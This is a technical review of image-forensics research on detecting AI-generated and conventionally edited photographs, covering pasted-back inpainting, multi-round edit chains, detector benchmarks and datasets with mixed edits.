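Pasting the original pixels back around an AI edit leaves the generated patch unchanged, so a detector that recognised generated content would flag the image both before and after. Nebioglu and colleagues based a test on this, called Inpainting Exchange (INP-X). They edited photographs of faces, streets, rooms and everyday subjects with three latent diffusion inpainters (Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney and Kandinsky 2.2), then copied the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask. This gave 30,000 matched triplets, each with a real photograph, a fully regenerated edit and a pasted-back version of the same edit. All three went through the same JPEG save, so the file format doesn't distinguish them. About half of the masks cover less than 5% of the picture.

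The table gives accuracy, the share of correct answers on equal numbers of real and edited images, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers tested the commercial services Hive Moderation and Sightengine on 1,000 images each.

| Detector | Fully regenerated | Original pixels restored outside the edit |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.976 | 0.584 |
| B-Free | 0.974 | 0.811 |
| Corvi2023 | 0.942 | 0.554 |
| Sightengine | 0.926 | 0.555 |
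| Hive Moderation | 0.914 | 0.548 |
| C2P-CLIP | 0.696 | 0.562 |
| SPAI | 0.661 | 0.542 |
| UnivFD | 0.552 | 0.550 |

Most of the new errors are missed edits. Hive flagged 83% of the regenerated images but only 10% of the pasted-back ones, and false alarms stayed rare. UnivFD's performance barely dropped because it was already close to chance. Across all 16 systems in the study, the better a detector did on regenerated images, the more its performance dropped on pasted-back ones (a rank correlation of 0.95).

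B-Free held up best, mainly because it did well on larger edits. Where the mask covered more than 40% of the picture, it caught 99% of the pasted-back edits. Where the mask covered less than 5%, it caught 95% of the regenerated images but 51% of the pasted-back ones. Nebioglu and colleagues call the 51% chance level, which is too harsh. B-Free wrongly flags only about 2% of real photographs, so catching half of the smallest pasted-back edits is far better than guessing, though it still misses the other half.

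To find out what the detectors respond to, the researchers built versions of the pictures that change one ingredient at a time. These are the shares that Corvi2023 flagged as fake:

| Version | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 0.01 |
| Real photograph, only encoded and decoded | 0.91 |
| Regenerated background, with the real pixels put back inside the mask | 0.88 |
| Ordinary inpainting, fully regenerated | 0.89 |
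| Generated patch on the original background | 0.11 |
| Inpainting by RePaint, which has no autoencoder | 0.10 |

Replacing all the generated content with real pixels lowered the result only from 0.89 to 0.88, while removing the autoencoder trace from the background lowered it from 0.89 to 0.11. Other detectors also flagged real photographs that had only been encoded and decoded (DDA flagged 94% of them, C2P-CLIP 68% and SPAI 61%).

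Other explanations fit less well. The seam around the patch seems an unlikely cause, because accuracy stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 across seven ways of blending it. Ordinary damage to the picture, from blurring, an added spot of light or JPEG compression, had a much smaller effect and left Hive's accuracy at 0.885 or more. The researchers also tried to disguise regenerated images by removing the noise and adding realistic sensor noise. This lowered Corvi2023's score only to 0.833, while using the original pixels lowered it to 0.554.

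Corvi2023's accuracy on regenerated images was also higher for inpainters that leave a stronger trace in the background. It was 0.951 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.917 for SDXL, 0.882 for FLUX.1 and 0.548 for RePaint. Four inpainters is a small sample, but the order is consistent with the drop on FLUX.1 in TGIF2.

The generated patch contains evidence that it was generated. When Nebioglu and colleagues gave the detector Corvi2023 only the masked region, its accuracy was about 0.75, whichever version the region came from. In the whole picture, the background outweighed that evidence.

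Ordinary tools that restore the original background cause the same drop. Corvi2023 scored 0.951 on the default output of diffusers, a library for diffusion models, and 0.567 when an option in the library kept the original background. It scored 0.572 on the "only masked" setting of Automatic1111, an interface for Stable Diffusion, and 0.581 on Photoshop's Generative Fill. People seem to rely partly on the same background cue. In one study, 153 participants recognised 63.8% of the regenerated images and 56.2% of the pasted-back ones as edited, and they mistook 28.4% of the real photographs for edits.

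### False alarms on unedited photographs

A detector that responds to the autoencoder will also react to harmless pictures that have been through one. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* tests this with BG-REAL, a benchmark of 25,624 images made from 2,485 photographs, each with one main subject. Some edits paste the subject onto another real photograph (a splice). Others generate a new background, relight the subject, or change one small object behind it.

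Each type of edit has a matched control, an authentic picture given the same processing without a change of content. For splices, the control is the subject pasted onto a resampled copy of its own photograph. For most AI edits, it is the photograph passed through the autoencoder, with the original subject put back. A detector that recognises the edit should score the edited picture above its control.

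B-Free had the best AUROC on the main test set, 0.745, among seven detectors that the researchers ran without retraining. At the cut-off they had chosen on separate validation images, it flagged 94% of the autoencoder controls, 44% of the controls passed through a colour-matching network, 32% of the resampled controls and 35% of the authentic photographs. That false-alarm rate on authentic photographs is poor, and a stricter cut-off would lower all four rates.

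The pattern is the same without a cut-off. B-Free's AUROC was 0.113 for small local edits against their own autoencoder controls, whose content was unchanged. So in about 89% of such pairs, B-Free rated the control as more artificial than the image in which someone had removed or inserted an object.

Localisers had the opposite weakness on the same photographs. TruFor separated splices from their controls with an AUROC of 0.914, but its AUROC for generated backgrounds was 0.587. Mesorch, a newer localiser, scored 0.892 and 0.549. In a picture with a new background, the localisers tended to mark the genuine subject, because it is the part that looks pasted in. The correlation between predicted and true masks was therefore negative for every localiser that had not been retrained, down to −0.42.

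AI-image detectors sometimes respond to conventional edits. B-Free ranked the spliced backgrounds above their controls with an AUROC of 0.804. These edits cover most of the picture, so the result is weak evidence of how B-Free would handle a small splice. The study does not explain what B-Free responded to.

An earlier release of BG-REAL shows how easily such a test can go wrong. It stored authentic photographs in a lossless format and all the controls as JPEGs. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as format and size, flagged every control and 29.8% of the authentic photographs. The current release saves all versions of a photograph in the same format and quality, and the same classifier flags controls and authentic photographs at almost equal rates.

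### Undoing the edit

Instruction-based editors regenerate the whole picture. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on photographs edited with one of them, Google's Nano Banana. Without retraining, no detector scored an AUROC above 0.58. They then retrained TruFor, MVSS-Net and PIM, the pixel-inconsistency network of Kong and colleagues, on 10,000 such edits, each paired with its original. All three then scored at least 0.987 on new photographs, even for types of edit absent from the training data.

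To check whether the detectors had learned to recognise edits, Nguyen and colleagues took 630 edits and built several versions of each. One was the full edit. In another, they put the original pixels back over the edited area, so that the output of Nano Banana remained but the edit was gone. A third was the reverse, with the edited area pasted onto the untouched original. The last was a control for the seam: a patch of the original, processed like the edit and pasted back into place. All versions had the same resizing and compression. The table gives the AUROC of each version against the original photograph:

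| Version | TruFor before retraining | TruFor after retraining | MVSS-Net after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full edit | 0.486 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Editor's output with the edit undone | 0.521 | 0.824 | 0.985 |
| Edited area on the original photograph | 0.504 | 0.719 | 0.921 |
| Seam control | 0.497 | 0.490 | 0.507 |

Both retrained detectors detected the picture without the edit more easily than the picture with only the edit. The scores in the third row are still well above chance, but they are weak evidence that the detectors recognise changed content, because the edited area also carries the editor's trace. The masks also suggest that the detectors respond to this trace. Retrained TruFor marked 17.0% of the pixels that were far from the edit and had not visibly changed, compared with 7.4% before retraining.

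A trace that belongs to one editor should not help with another. Nguyen and colleagues took 390 photographs and had Nano Banana and Qwen-Image-Edit carry out the same instructions on them:

| Retrained detector | AUROC on Nano Banana edits | AUROC on Qwen-Image-Edit edits |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.941 | 0.412 |
| MVSS-Net | 1.000 | 0.690 |
| PIM | 0.932 | 0.703 |

On 4,893 edits by 18 other editors, the retrained detectors scored between 0.448 and 0.596 overall. The one clear exception was MVSS-Net, which scored 0.846 on Nano Banana Pro, a later model in the Nano Banana family. Nano Banana adds a SynthID watermark to its output, and Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether the detectors had learned the watermark, the effect of regeneration, or both.

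### How these failures combine in a hybrid image

After its second round of edits, the street photograph contains a spliced man and a pasted-back patch where the road sign stood. Both regions have a different history from the background, so a localiser such as CAT-Net could plausibly mark both, but its mask would not show which one came from a generative model. An AI-image detector would probably classify the picture as real because the patch is small and the background is original.

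After the third round, in which an AI edit turned the car red, an AI-image detector now has a good chance of flagging the picture if it can recognise that editor's traces. The localiser probably no longer flags the man, because the editor regenerated him along with the street. A newspaper told only that AI was involved may look at the car and never ask whether the man was there.

Pasting can also come last, as when someone runs a photograph through an AI editor and then restores one face from the original. The face is the only genuine part, and it differs from everything around it. BG-REAL suggests that a localiser trained on splicing would mark the face as the forgery. Restoring more of the original would also remove more of the trace that an AI-image detector relies on.

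Harmless processing can cause the opposite mistake. If the sender had sharpened an ordinary splice with an AI upscaler, the localiser might miss the splice, and the AI-image detector might flag the picture for a reason unrelated to the splice. Accepting an alarm from either tool would not reliably fix this, because CAT-Net and PatchCraft, the best tool of each kind in TGIF2, both performed worse in the upscaling test. A positive result from an AI-image detector therefore does not establish that a model invented the scene, and a negative result does not rule out a small pasted-back edit.

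### Retraining localisers with masks

The most direct remedy is to train localisers on regenerated images with the correct masks. When Mareen and colleagues did this, average F1 on regenerated images rose from 0.14 to 0.75 for TruFor and from 0.13 to 0.74 for MMFusion, so these images do contain usable local evidence.

TruFor's scores depended on the masks used in training. After training on edited objects from all the generators, it scored 0.69 on objects that FLUX.1 dev had replaced and 0.46 on random rectangles. In one test picture, the edit had changed a sign in the background, but a version trained on objects marked a tennis racket instead. The training set contained no edited rackets, so the model had learned a general preference for prominent objects. Adding random rectangles to the training data raised the scores to 0.82 on objects and 0.88 on rectangles.

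Retraining on one generator's edits did not carry over to others. When TruFor was trained only on FLUX.1 edits of objects, it scored between 0.78 and 0.90 on new FLUX.1 object edits, but 0.20 on SDXL and 0.10 on Stable Diffusion 2. Even after training on all the generators, it reached only 0.49 on objects that Stable Diffusion 2 had replaced. FLUX.1 edits were thus easier to localise after retraining, although they are harder for AI-image detectors to detect. Mareen and colleagues found that the visual quality of the edits did not explain the gap between the generators.

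Location labels helped less in *Seeing the Edit*. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, which reads an image and answers in text, to give a verdict and draw boxes around the edits. They trained a second version to give only the verdict. Both reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new Nano Banana edits. On Qwen-Image-Edit, the AUROC was 0.669 with box training and 0.623 without it.

### Mixing in pasted-back edits

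Nebioglu and colleagues tried to break the dependence on the background by changing the training data. They trained EfficientNet, a standard image classifier, on different mixtures and measured its accuracy:

| Training data | Regenerated edits | Pasted-back edits | Pasted-back edits by FLUX.1, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerated only | 0.952 | 0.567 | 0.541 |
| Half regenerated, half pasted-back | 0.888 | 0.681 | 0.578 |
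| One quarter regenerated, three quarters pasted-back | 0.866 | 0.694 | 0.586 |

The half-and-half mixture gained 11.4 points on pasted-back edits but lost 6.4 on regenerated ones. Even the best mixture stayed below 0.7 on pasted-back edits and below 0.6 on the unfamiliar generator. Increasing the training data tenfold added about 7.5 points, so the researchers argue that detectors need a different design, such as supervision for each patch of the image.

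They also compared maps of the image regions the networks relied on with the true masks. Training on pasted-back edits shifted EfficientNet's maps slightly towards the edited area, raising the average IoU on pasted-back images from 0.476 to 0.486. This gain is too small to make the network a useful localiser.

Retraining B-Free gave a similar result. With a half-and-half mixture, its accuracy rose from 0.811 to 0.836 on pasted-back edits, and from 0.56 to 0.64 on small pasted-back edits. Training it further on regenerated images alone lowered its accuracy on pasted-back edits to 0.628, because training on those images teaches a detector to use the background.

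### Training against the processing itself

BG-REAL's controls allow a more targeted approach. During training, each detector sees an edited picture, its matched control and the authentic original together. Two penalties are then added to the detector's usual training objective:

ranking penalty = max(0, 1 − (score of edited picture − score of control))

invariance penalty = |probability for control − probability for original|

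The ranking penalty uses the detector's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. If the edited picture scores 2.0 and its control 1.5, the margin is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5. The penalty falls to zero once the edited picture scores at least 1 higher than its control. If the detector gives the control a probability of 0.8 and the original 0.3, the invariance penalty is also 0.5. Together, the penalties train the detector to score edited pictures above pictures that were only processed, and to give processed pictures about the same probability as their originals.

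*Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* found significant gains in only two of 12 comparisons across two detectors, after correction for multiple tests. Mesorch's AUROC for local edits against their autoencoder controls rose from 0.777 to 0.860, and the other detector improved on types of subject that were not in its training data. Mesorch's F1 for locating the same local edits fell from 0.436 to 0.335, though the results varied widely between training runs.

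Nguyen and colleagues tried the same idea with Nano Banana. They added 3,000 pairs of images to the training data of their vision-language model. Each pair had an edited picture, labelled as edited, and the same picture with the edit undone, labelled as authentic. The AUROC on Qwen-Image-Edit rose from 0.669 to 0.701. But the model still separated the undone edits from the original photographs almost as well as before (0.691, down from 0.699), so it had not unlearned the trace. When the model was trained on about five times as many edits, without these pairs, its AUROC was slightly higher on Qwen-Image-Edit, at 0.721, but fell to 0.439 on older edits by DALL-E 2.

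Retraining on BG-REAL without the extra penalties helped more than the penalties did. BG-REAL's training set is the only one in these studies that combines conventional splices with AI edits, in separate images. Mesorch's AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.946, and it flagged only about 7% of the autoencoder controls. Against matched controls, it scored 0.986 on spliced backgrounds and 0.973 on generated ones, so one detector can learn to recognise both kinds of edit when they replace most of the picture. Mesorch scored lower on local edits (0.777) and on backgrounds from generators not in its training data (0.869 for SDXL and 0.840 for FLUX.1).

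## What happens to the traces when an image is edited several times?

A new round of editing can add traces, cover older ones or erase them, depending on how much of the image it rewrites. A splice, or an AI edit pasted back into the image, destroys only the traces beneath it. In the street photograph, the spliced man and the filled patch where the road sign stood can both keep their traces because they do not overlap. If the sign had overlapped the man's shoulder, the fill would have replaced only that part of him and the seam around it. An editor that returns a fully regenerated image can damage the traces of all earlier rounds.

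### A splice and a whole-image AI edit, in both orders

The comparison below covers two edits from the example, splicing in the man and running the whole picture through an instruction-based editor to turn the car red. It is based on reasoning from known traces, not on experimental results.

| Part of the final picture | Splice first, AI edit last | AI edit first, splice last |
|---|---|---|
| Street | Autoencoder trace, no camera traces | Autoencoder trace, no camera traces |
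| Man | Autoencoder trace, no camera traces | Camera traces from his own photograph |
| Edge around the man | Mostly smoothed away | Seam present |
| Red car | Slightly different texture from the street | Slightly different texture from the street |

If a man is pasted into a street photo and an AI editor then regenerates the whole image, the man and the street will carry the same recent traces, and a localiser will probably miss him. Mistakes in the scene, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, could survive, but the editor may correct those too. Pandolfini and colleagues note that regeneration often changes people's identity and the lighting, so the man may no longer closely match the photograph he came from.

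If the splice comes last, the man is the only part of the picture that still looks like camera output. A tool for detecting generated content would mark the street but not the man, and a careless reader could conclude that he is the only genuine part of the scene. A splicing localiser would probably correctly identify him as spliced, but it could easily miss the car because the contrast around him is much stronger.

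In the second case, the JPEG evidence depends on how the forger saved the editor's output. If the forger saved it as a JPEG, the street is compressed twice on the same grid, and the man stands out as he would in an ordinary splice. If the forger saved it as a lossless file, the street is compressed only once, and the man, cut from a JPEG, is the region with earlier compression, which reverses the usual pattern.

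### A test with chains of AI edits

Heo and Woo (2025), in *FakeChain*, tested the effect of the last step directly, but only on faces and only with AI tools. They used the face-swapping program FaceFusion; StyleGAN3 and StyleSwin, two generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator; and the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL. They chained these tools in 20 two-tool and 24 three-tool sequences, running each tool on the previous one's output, and made 25,000 images per sequence.

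They then trained ordinary detectors on images from a single step. The table gives F1 for Xception, an image classifier, after training on single face swaps:

| Last step in the test images | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 0.994 | 0.965 | 0.997 |
| GAN | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Diffusion | 0.220 | 0.094 | 0.053 |

The detector found the fake whenever the last step was a face swap, regardless of the earlier steps, but mostly failed when the last step was something else. Heo and Woo conclude that detectors rely on traces of the last step rather than the accumulated history of edits.

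The low scores are weaker evidence of overwriting than they look. The detector saw no GAN or diffusion images in training, so it fails on them even in the one-step column, where there is nothing to overwrite. Only two of the eight two-step chains that end in diffusion start with a face swap, so most of the failures in that group come from unfamiliar generators.

Heo and Woo's frequency analysis is better evidence. They averaged the frequency spectra of images from each chain. When a GAN or diffusion model came last, its pattern dominated and the earlier one largely disappeared. When FaceFusion came last, the earlier pattern remained. This fits the difference between regenerated and pasted-back edits, since FaceFusion blends a new face into an existing picture, while the other four tools generate the picture again. The amount of information that image features share between the first step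 and later ones fits less well. It was small for every tool (0.012 to 0.014) and dropped most in chains that ended with FaceFusion.

Training on longer chains of edits can help. Xception trained on one-step diffusion images scored 1.00 on those, 0.886 on two-step chains ending in diffusion and 0.797 on three-step ones. After training on the two-step chains, it scored at least 0.997 on all three.

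### MultiEdit: faces edited by up to five tools

Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Tool Image Editing Attribution in Facial Forgery*, come closer to the hybrid case, because one of their tools is conventional. Their dataset, MultiEdit, has about 517,000 images, all of faces. The tools are:

- FaceFusion and DiffSwap, which swap faces
- CSD-MT and SHMT, which transfer makeup from a reference photograph and retouch skin
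- FLUX.1 Kontext, an instruction-based editor
- OpenCV, a library of ordinary image-processing routines, which the researchers used to reshape faces, smooth skin and add makeup without generating anything

The researchers built MultiEdit from 200 real portraits. They edited each portrait with up to four beauty tools in varying order, using none twice, and sometimes swapped the face first. Face swaps never came later, because the researchers assumed that people do not beautify a face and then replace it. After each round, a program checked that the picture had changed neither too little nor too much, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL judged whether the edit had worked. Its judgments matched people's more than 90% of the time. MultiEdit has 43,168 images with one round of editing, 129,385 each with two, three and four rounds, and 86,127 with five.

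A five-round sequence must include a face swap and all four beauty tools, so every five-round image contains both conventional and AI edits. MultiEdit is therefore a rare source of evidence from true hybrids, although Liu and colleagues do not analyse them as a separate group.

#### Does the first tool stay detectable?

Liu and colleagues trained detectors to tell real portraits from portraits that one beauty tool had edited once, then tested them on portraits in which other tools had edited the same face further. They tried F3-Net, which examines frequency content, and DNA-Det, which was designed to identify the generator behind an image. For both, recall fell markedly as the number of later edits grew. Each detector had learned the traces of only one tool, and later tools altered those traces, so the detectors missed more images even though the images had been edited more.

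#### Naming every tool

The main task is to list every tool used to edit the picture, in any order. The two face swappers share a label, so there are five labels, each with a yes-or-no answer. Strict accuracy counts a picture as correct only if all five answers are right. Toolwise accuracy gives credit for each right answer, so a picture with one mistake scores 0 on strict accuracy and 0.8 on toolwise accuracy.

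The paper's own method, DPEC, has two branches. One takes the image itself as input. The other slides a 16 × 16 pixel window over the image, two pixels at a time, and converts each window to frequencies with the transform that JPEG uses. Each branch then uses the other's output to determine which patches matter. DPEC uses both because editing tools can leave similar traces in one and different traces in the other. OpenCV and FLUX.1 changed the frequency content in similar ways but differed clearly in how far they changed the pixel values. The two makeup tools and the face swappers showed the opposite pattern.

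DPEC also controls how often it trains on images with one, two, three, four or five rounds. After each pass through the data, it measures the error rate e for each group and sets that group's sampling weight:

weight = √(1 − e/λ) if e is below λ, otherwise 0

The setting λ starts at 0.5 and rises by 1 after every pass. If the error rate on five-round images is 0.32, their weight is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 at the start and 0.89 when λ is 1.5. Hard images therefore count for more as training goes on.

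The table gives strict accuracy for DPEC and the nine baselines, most of them standard image classifiers or fake-image detectors that the researchers trained on the same data:

| Method | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPEC | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.931 | 0.892 | 0.874 |
| F3-Net | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.913 | 0.855 | 0.809 |
| FatFormer | 0.951 | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.611 |
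| ResNet50 | 0.889 | 0.865 | 0.719 | 0.597 | 0.525 |
| ResNet18 | 0.798 | 0.712 | 0.527 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.944 | 0.831 | 0.606 | 0.422 | 0.316 |
| Xception | 0.851 | 0.701 | 0.544 | 0.361 | 0.257 |
| NPR | 0.773 | 0.389 | 0.334 | 0.215 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-VL, trained for the task | 0.399 | 0.153 | 0.167 | 0.170 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-VL, untrained | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

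Every method does worse on five rounds than on one. The correct answer for a five-round image is always "all five tools", so DPEC's strict accuracy of 0.874 means it missed at least one tool in about 13% of these images. Its toolwise accuracy falls much less than its strict accuracy, from 0.999 to 0.974, because when it fails, it usually gets only one tool wrong.

#### Large edits hide small ones

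Liu and colleagues checked whether the size of the edits explains the misses. They took the four- and five-round images and asked whether the first two and the last two rounds had each changed more than half of the face. The table gives DPEC's recall for the earliest tools:

| First two rounds | Last two rounds | Recall, first tool | Recall, second tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | 0.997 | 0.959 |
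| Large | Large | 0.983 | 0.959 |
| Small | Large | 0.911 | 0.940 |

A small edit followed by large ones is the hardest case. The first tool goes undetected about 9% of the time, compared with 0.3% when a large edit is followed by small ones.

Heatmaps show that DPEC often relied on the neck and hair instead of the face to recognise OpenCV edits. The researchers think this is because the other tools had also changed the facial skin, leaving clearer evidence around its edges. If so, a conventional edit can remain recognisable wherever it extends beyond the AI edits. However, the heatmaps are only examples and do not measure this effect.

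MultiEdit covers only faces, which are a special case because the subject fills a predictable area and all the tools edit that area. The training and test sets use different people in a 9:1 split, so the test images come from only about 20 original portraits. DPEC's output is also limited to a fixed list, so it cannot give a reliable answer for a tool that was not in its training data.

### CapsFake: photographs edited over one to five rounds

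*CapsFake* (Nguyen, Khan and Khalil, 2025) reports the opposite trend, with its detector becoming more accurate as the number of editing rounds increased. The detector, also called CapsFake, uses an image's visual features, an automatically written caption and the image's frequency content to decide whether someone has altered it.

The paper is about AI edits that follow typed instructions, and it presents the multi-round test as part of that problem. But the test images come from SEED-Data-Edit, a dataset for training image editors, and *SEED-Data-Edit Technical Report* (2024) explains that Photoshop experts made this part of it, in up to five rounds per image. The experts removed, added and replaced objects, and changed text, patterns and people's actions. The test therefore mainly covers skilled manual editing, although Photoshop also has AI tools, which the experts may have used for some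 changes. Some of the starting pictures came from JourneyDB, a collection of images made by the AI generator Midjourney, so not every "original" was a photograph.

The table gives F1 for CapsFake and the five detectors that the researchers compared with it in this test:

| Detector | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFake | 0.735 | 0.870 | 0.931 | 0.957 | 0.964 |
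| UnivConv2B | 0.686 | 0.742 | 0.801 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| UnivCLIP | 0.521 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.827 | 0.837 |
| DE-FAKE | 0.480 | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| ObjectFormer | 0.542 | 0.613 | 0.691 | 0.820 | 0.786 |
| DCT | 0.592 | 0.601 | 0.599 | 0.593 | 0.564 |

The paper lists CapsFake's F1 after three rounds of editing as 0.909, which is the same as its recall, but the published precision of 0.954 and that recall give an F1 of 0.931. DCT, which uses frequency content alone, is the only detector that did not improve.

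Each column has its own training and test images. The table therefore compares detectors trained on one-round images with detectors trained on five-round images, and does not test one detector on the same pictures after each round of edits. The amount of training data cannot explain the rise, because the five-round set is the smallest, with 3,223 training pairs of original and edited images against 14,538 for one round. Its test set is also small, at 404 pairs.

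### Why detection can get easier while attribution gets harder

The studies disagree less than their scores suggest, because they asked their detectors different things:

| Test | Images | Task | Result with more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and Woo | AI-edited and AI-generated faces | Real or fake | Mostly holds if the last step is familiar; poor otherwise |
| Liu and colleagues, detectors trained on one tool | Faces, AI and conventional edits | Real or fake | Falls |
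| Liu and colleagues, DPEC | Faces, AI and conventional edits | Name all the tools | Falls from 0.994 to 0.874 |
| Nguyen, Khan and Khalil | Varied scenes, Photoshop edits | Altered or not | Rises from 0.735 to 0.964 |

A detector needs to notice only one edit to call an image altered, but it must notice every edit to name all the tools used. Suppose it has an 80% chance of noticing each edit, independently of the others. After five edits, it notices at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997, and all five with a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.33. As the number of edits grows, the first probability rises and the second falls, even if no edit damages the traces of another.

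Overwriting makes attribution harder still. DPEC gets 0.874 of the five-round images right. It would get about 0.97 right if it kept its one-round accuracy of 0.994 for each of five independent edits. The comparison is rough because the one-round figure also includes tools that DPEC named wrongly, but the shortfall is consistent with large later edits covering small early ones.

The size of the edited area also matters, because larger edits are generally easier to detect. If each round changes a different 4% of a photograph, five rounds change 20%. The edited area probably grows this way in SEED-Data-Edit, since its experts worked on different regions and *ImgEdit* (2025), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises SEED-Data-Edit's rounds for not interacting. Nguyen, Khan and Khalil did not measure the edited area, so this explanation of their rising scores is untested, but they do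 suggest that large edits made another of their test sets, MagicBrush, easier.

In MultiEdit, later rounds mostly edit the same face again rather than new parts of the image. Liu and colleagues used a score designed to match human perception to measure how different the edited portraits look from the originals, and found that the difference did not keep growing between two rounds and five. They suggest that each round partly replaces the effect of the one before.

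Recovering the order of the edits is even harder. *SEED* (Hoi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a set of AI-edited faces, unrelated to SEED-Data-Edit. The best methods tested on it recovered the exact edit history of about 93% of images after one edit and about 25% after four.

A whole-image AI edit in the last round gives a detector the largest possible area to recognise and leaves the weakest traces of every earlier edit. AI upscaling can do the same without changing the scene, and in TGIF2 it hid pasted patches from the localisers. Liu and colleagues warn that a tool that recognises only one edit may report a harmless one and miss the malicious one.

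## Which datasets contain mixed or repeated edits?

To train a detector on hybrid images, or to check how well it does, researchers need pictures whose edits they already know. Few datasets have any. The word "hybrid" does not help to find them, because it can describe three different things:

- a dataset with conventional edits and AI edits in separate images, where no single picture need be a hybrid
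- an image that carries both kinds of edit
- an image that carries both kinds over several rounds, in a dataset that also records the rounds

The names of the edits can also be misleading. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues, 2026) presents AUDITS, a benchmark of 530,640 images, of which 459,509 are edited. A diffusion model called GLIGEN generated its "spliced" objects. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIXAR, a benchmark of more than 420,000 image pairs. PIXAR lists splicing among its eight types of edit, but generative models made all eight. Neither benchmark contains conventional edits.

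Most datasets with several rounds of editing also use only one kind of edit. Images in *DiffSeg30k* (2025) go through up to three rounds, and some in *SAGI* (2025) go through extra rounds with different models, but every round is AI inpainting. The edits in the multi-round part of SEED-Data-Edit, which supplied the CapsFake test, are mostly manual.

The table adds the datasets that have both kinds of edits. One of them, EditGroup-45K, comes from *Can We Model the Artifacts Explicitly?* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

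| Dataset | Edited images | Kinds of edit | Both kinds in one image? | Rounds | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUDITS | 459,509 | AI | No | 1 | Mask |
| PIXAR | More than 420,000 | AI | No | 1 or more | Map of pixel changes, type of object, description |
| TGIF2 | 271,788 | AI | No | 1 | Mask, pasted-back or regenerated |
| DiffSeg30k | About 30,000 | AI | No | Up to 3 | Mask |
| BG-REAL | 25,624, including controls | Splices and AI edits | No | 1 | Mask, matched control |
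| EditGroup-45K | 232,520 | 60% conventional, 40% AI | No | 1 | Kind of edit, source photograph |
| GIFTBench, single edits | 98,336 | Splicing, copy-move, removal, AI | No | 1 | Mask, family and purpose of the edit |
| GIFTBench, Fusion | 6,675 | One edit, then AI inpainting along its edge | Yes, if the first edit is conventional | 2 | Mask |
| GIFTBench, Multi-Source | 10,002 | Two to four edits pasted together | Possible, in an unstated share | None | Mask for each edit |
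| MultiEdit | About 517,000, all faces | AI tools and OpenCV | Yes, in at least 86,127 | Up to 5 | Tools used |

### EditGroup-45K

EditGroup-45K groups each edited image with the photograph it came from. It has 45,546 groups, which contain 52,074 authentic photographs and 232,520 edited images, with at least one of each per group. For the street photograph, a group could hold the original, a copy with the man spliced in and another copy from which an AI model had removed the sign, but not a copy with both changes.

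People made 140,137 of the edits (60.3%) by hand, with Photoshop and other tools. AI systems, including Qwen-Edit, Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1, made the other 92,383 (39.7%). Zhu and colleagues also sort the images by type:

| Type | Images |
|---|---|
| Copy-move | 70,958 |
| Splicing | 60,603 |
| Inpainting | 50,911 |
| Full-image generation | 50,048 |

These four numbers add up to 232,520, and so do the counts of manual and AI edits. Each image therefore has one type and is counted as either manual or AI, not both. "Hybrid" describes EditGroup-45K as a collection, not its individual images.

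Going by the counts, "inpainting" here also includes some manual edits. Copy-move and splicing account for 131,561 images, 8,576 fewer than the manual total. If all of those are manual and all the full-image generations are AI, the other 8,576 manual images must be inpainting done by hand, presumably the removals that Zhu and colleagues list among their manual edits.

Some images could still combine AI and conventional edits with no record of it, since Photoshop includes AI tools. About 11% of the edited images use two or more source photographs, but this is a sign of splicing, not of mixed editing methods.

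The groups are useful because a detector can compare an edited picture with its original. Zhu and colleagues first trained a network to judge whether one image was an edit of another, then trained it to localise edits in the usual way. Its average F1 on five unfamiliar datasets was 0.587, compared with 0.532 for a network that skipped the first step and 0.529 for one that had learned only to label single EditGroup-45K images as real or edited. So the improvement came from the links between the images, not from the extra images alone.

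### GIFTBench's four families of edit

*GIFTBench* has 115,013 edited images, all made from ADE20K, a public collection of photographs with labelled regions. A vision-language model planned the edits, various editing programs carried them out, and automatic checks and human reviewers removed the failures. Most of the images have a single edit from one of four families:

| Family | Images | Method |
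|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 23,000 | Paste an object or background from another photograph |
| Copy-move | 23,273 | Clone texture or move an object within the photograph |
| Removal | 23,454 | Fill the hole with an older inpainting algorithm or a neural network |
| AI edit | 28,609 | Add, remove or replace content in a marked region with a diffusion model |

The removal family includes both conventional and AI edits. Some fill the hole with a fixed algorithm that spreads the surrounding colours into it, and others use a neural network trained to generate the fill.

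To find out whether skill at one family carries over to another, the researchers trained five localisers on one family at a time and tested each on all four. The table gives F1 for TruFor:

| Trained on | Splicing | Copy-move | Removal | AI edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Copy-move | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Removal | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| AI edit | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

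TruFor does well only on the family of edits it has seen. When a localiser was tested on an unfamiliar family, it mostly missed edited pixels and seldom marked untouched areas. If that holds for hybrids, a localiser trained on copy-move would probably produce a clean-looking mask of the spliced man in the street photograph and leave the AI patch blank. The examiner could not tell from the mask that an edit was missing.

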